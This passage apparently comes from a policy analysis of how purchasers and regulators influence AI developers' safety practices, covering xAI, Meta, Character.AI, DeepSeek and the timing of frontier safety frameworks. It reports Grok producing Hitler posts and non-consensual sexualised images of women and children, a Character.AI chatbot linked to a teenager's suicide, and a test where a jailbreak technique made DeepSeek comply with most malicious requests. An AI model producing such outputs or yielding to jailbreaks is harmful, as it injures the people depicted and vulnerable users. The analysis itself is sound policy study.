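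GSA reacted more strongly, at least briefly. It had planned to offer Grok to agencies together with products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but left xAI out when it announced the others in early August. Employees told WIRED they thought the Hitler posts were the reason. By the end of the month, a senior GSA official had told staff in an email seen by WIRED that the White House wanted Grok back on the schedule as soon as possible. In September GSA announced that agencies could use Grok until March 2027 for 42 cents each.

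xAI did something in between that a careful buyer might have asked for. It had released Grok 4 in July without a system card, and researchers at rival companies had criticised it for that. On 20 August it published a card for the model, along with the final version of its frontier safety framework. The timing would suit a story in which GSA demanded the documents before letting xAI back in, but nothing public supports that story, and WIRED's account has the White House simply overruling GSA. There is also a better explanation. Three weeks earlier xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a framework.

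A second, worse episode came in early January 2026, when users of X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These changes reached ordinary users, and the governments that pressed for them all acted as regulators rather than as customers.

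Government buyers continued to adopt Grok. On 12 January, in the middle of the scandal, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that GSA officials had warned the White House about Grok's safety, which suggests that concerns on the buying side were overruled. *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Grok for Government reached the Pentagon's AI platform at the start of September. It had passed Impact Level 5, the department's security standard for sensitive unclassified information. Later that month Musk shared a post saying that Grok was helping to power America.gov, the government's new AI website (24/7 Wall St., *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub*, 2026).

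No public buyer is known to have made a purchase from xAI conditional on its safety practices. The accreditation concerned data, and the FedRAMP High authorization that xAI has sought would too. California plans vendor certifications that would cover intimate images shared without consent, quite possibly with Grok in mind, but it has not published any.

The buyers' indifference is partly reasonable. An officer who uses Grok to summarise logistics reports won't encounter its image tools, and xAI separates its products by how permissive they are. SpaceX described Grok's explicit modes in its filing as "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). An agency can therefore buy the standard offering and leave the explicit modes to consumers.

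If xAI's Pentagon agreement runs for two years, as Anthropic's did, it is worth at most $100 million a year, about 3 per cent of the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* reports that SpaceX expects hundreds of millions of dollars in legal costs from lawsuits and investigations involving xAI and Grok. Some of those concern copyright and privacy, but the courts are still a much bigger financial threat to xAI than a lost sale.

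In principle the government has far more leverage than that, because xAI's parent, SpaceX, is one of its largest contractors. SpaceX warns investors that its relationships with federal agencies matter to its business. But the government also depends on SpaceX, which in 2025 flew 11 of the 12 national security launches in its class and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. An agency that wanted to penalize SpaceX over a chatbot would have to consider its own need for satellite launches.

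### Meta and the price of a free model

Because Meta gives its Llama models away, a buyer that dislikes Meta's practices has no payment to withhold.

In September 2025 GSA announced an arrangement to help agencies use Meta's Llama models, which were already free and so required no price negotiation. GSA's role was to check that Llama met federal security and legal requirements so that each agency didn't have to. The announcement mentioned no test for severe risks and no commitment about how Meta would develop future models. Meta received a government endorsement and apparently gave up nothing in return.

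Meta had earlier loosened one of its rules in response to government interest. Llama's usage policy prohibited military uses, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. It did so without the kind of threat that the Pentagon later made against Anthropic.

Meta published a frontier safety framework in February 2025 even though it had almost no AI customers. The first section lists this kind of finding as evidence against the view that purchasing requirements cause developers to test their models.

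Meta's position may be changing. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, a model whose weights it keeps private. Meta can charge for a closed model, and the government's voluntary review can cover it. If Meta starts selling access to companies, their risk teams will ask for a SOC 2 report. Companies that already have business customers for open models have been more vocal about federal terms. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among those that objected to a draft clause that might have excluded open-source AI.

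### Character.AI without any buyers to ask

Around 20 million people use Character.AI each month, and for years many of them were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. Character.AI announced new protections the same day. In December, days after families in Texas also sued, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead.

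California followed in October 2025 by enacting SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and lets injured people sue. Two weeks later Character.AI said it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18, and it did so by late November. The company agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026.

No purchasing condition described so far has produced a change as drastic as the company's decision to shut minors out of its main product. The company had good reason to fear more lawsuits, and a bill in Congress would have banned AI companions for minors. The change was also fairly cheap by then, since minors were less than a tenth of its users, according to the company. A condition is more likely to work when it costs little to meet, whoever imposes it.

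Courts and child-safety laws deal with harm to victims who can sue, such as a teenager whose despair a chatbot encouraged. They would do little about risks that haven't yet hurt anyone, which frontier safety frameworks are meant to address. Character.AI has no publicly known framework, and it has less need of one because it doesn't train frontier models.

### DeepSeek and exclusion

Governments have restricted DeepSeek more than any American consumer developer. Within weeks of the release of its R1 model in January 2025, Taiwan, Australia, Texas and the US Navy had banned DeepSeek from government systems. They worried mainly that the Chinese government could obtain users' data.

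There is no sign that these bans changed DeepSeek's practices. It had almost no sales to those governments to lose, and better security would not have won their business because they objected to its being based in China. Such a ban protects the buyer's data but does not require the supplier to change anything.

Regulators that could cut off DeepSeek's access to consumers had more success in changing its practices. South Korea's privacy commission found that DeepSeek was sending users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads of the app stopped there in February 2025 and resumed in late April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, let users keep their prompts out of training, and stopped sending prompts to a company owned by ByteDance. Italy's competition authority closed a case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers might be false.

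Neither case concerned severe risks. CAISI did evaluate DeepSeek's safety, which it could do without an agreement because the weights are public. It reported in September 2025 that, when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. This was a clear finding for buyers, but the agencies most likely to read it had already stopped using the product.

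### What explains the frameworks

If buyers had pushed developers to publish frontier safety frameworks, the frameworks should appear after a developer enters the business market, as audit reports do.

| Developer | First product for organisations | First audit report | First frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API, June 2020 | SOC 2 advertised by August 2023 | December 2023 |
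| Anthropic | API, March 2023 | SOC 2, date not public | September 2023 |
| xAI | API, late 2024 | SOC 2 advertised December 2025 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 |
| Meta | Llama 2 with a commercial licence, July 2023 | None known for its AI models | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek | API, by 2024 | None known | None known |
| Character.AI | None known | None known | None known |

The audit dates in the table are consistent with developers responding to buyers' requests for audits. The safety frameworks seem to fit that explanation less well, because xAI drafted its framework ten months before it launched Grok Business, and Meta has a framework but no audit report.

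The Seoul commitments explain these two dates much better. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published on 3 February and xAI on the 10th. Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, which sell mostly to businesses, published theirs that same month. It is unlikely that customers of five such different companies all began insisting on frameworks within the same few weeks. DeepSeek didn't sign at Seoul and has no known framework, which is consistent with this explanation, but one company is weak evidence.

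A deadline seems to have done more to get documents written than to improve their quality. xAI's draft applied only to unspecified future models, and the company missed its own target of finishing it within three months.

The Seoul summit can't have prompted the earliest frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before it. Anthropic's founders started the company largely out of concern about the dangers of AI, and both companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Their frameworks were probably motivated more by their staff's beliefs and a wish to shape future regulation than by customer questionnaires.

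The two newer sets of rules came too late to explain any developer's first framework. California's SB 53 passed in September 2025, after every framework in the table. The EU's code of practice appeared in July 2025 and probably helped to produce xAI's final version, but it can't explain Meta's framework, since Meta refused to sign the code. Both sets of rules make frameworks harder to abandon, which matters because a company can easily drop a voluntary promise once its deadline has passed. SB 53 applies to Meta even if it gives its models away.

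Some of the companies that signed at Seoul may have done so partly to please governments that might later buy from them. But the Chinese developer Zhipu also signed, and it had no realistic prospect of selling to the American government, which put it on a trade blacklist eight months later.

### How a purchaser can still reach consumers

Enterprise and government buyers can influence a consumer developer even if it has few of them as customers. This happens most directly through a shared model. Grok's API gives businesses access to the same family of models that serves Grok's 117 million users, so if a business got xAI to change how it trains those models, the change would reach everyone. The customers must bring in enough revenue to influence the developer. xAI probably doesn't have such customers yet, but OpenAI does, and its consumers stand to benefit from whatever those customers demand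 of the model itself.

Resellers offer a second route, but it works badly for open models because the reseller can alter the model itself. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud in January 2025, it said it had first put the model through red teaming and safety evaluations. Its president, Brad Smith, later told the Senate that Microsoft had altered the model to remove harmful effects, and that it didn't let its own employees use DeepSeek's app. Microsoft's changes made the model safer for its own customers but didn't reach people using DeepSeek's app. A reseller can't alter a closed model itself, so it would have to ask the developer for changes, which might then also benefit the developer's consumers.

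Purchasing requirements may influence consumer developers most when those developers want to sell to organisations. SpaceX plans to win more companies and agencies with a specialised sales force and with engineers who work inside a customer's business. It promises that data in Grok Teams, a product for smaller organisations, stays private and is never used for training. A consumer firm that wants organisational customers will meet their conditions before it earns much from them, as xAI did with SOC 2 and the search company Perplexity did with FedRAMP. OpenAI's year shows how quickly this approach can succeed. However, firms entering this market supply what buyers ask for, which so far means security paperwork. If the risk teams at large banks began to ask for a frontier safety framework, a consumer developer hoping to sell to them would have a reason to write a good one.

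Consumer firms also depend on one group of organisational buyers, advertisers. Advertisers care a great deal about what appears beside their brands, and many left X after Musk bought it in 2022 and relaxed its content rules. X earned $4.4 billion from advertising that year, according to Social Media Today, while the entire AI segment, including subscriptions, took in $3.2 billion in 2025. X didn't restore the old rules, and in 2024 it sued a group of advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott. An owner willing to lose more than a billion dollars a year over a principle is as hard for buyers to influence as Anthropic was for the Pentagon.
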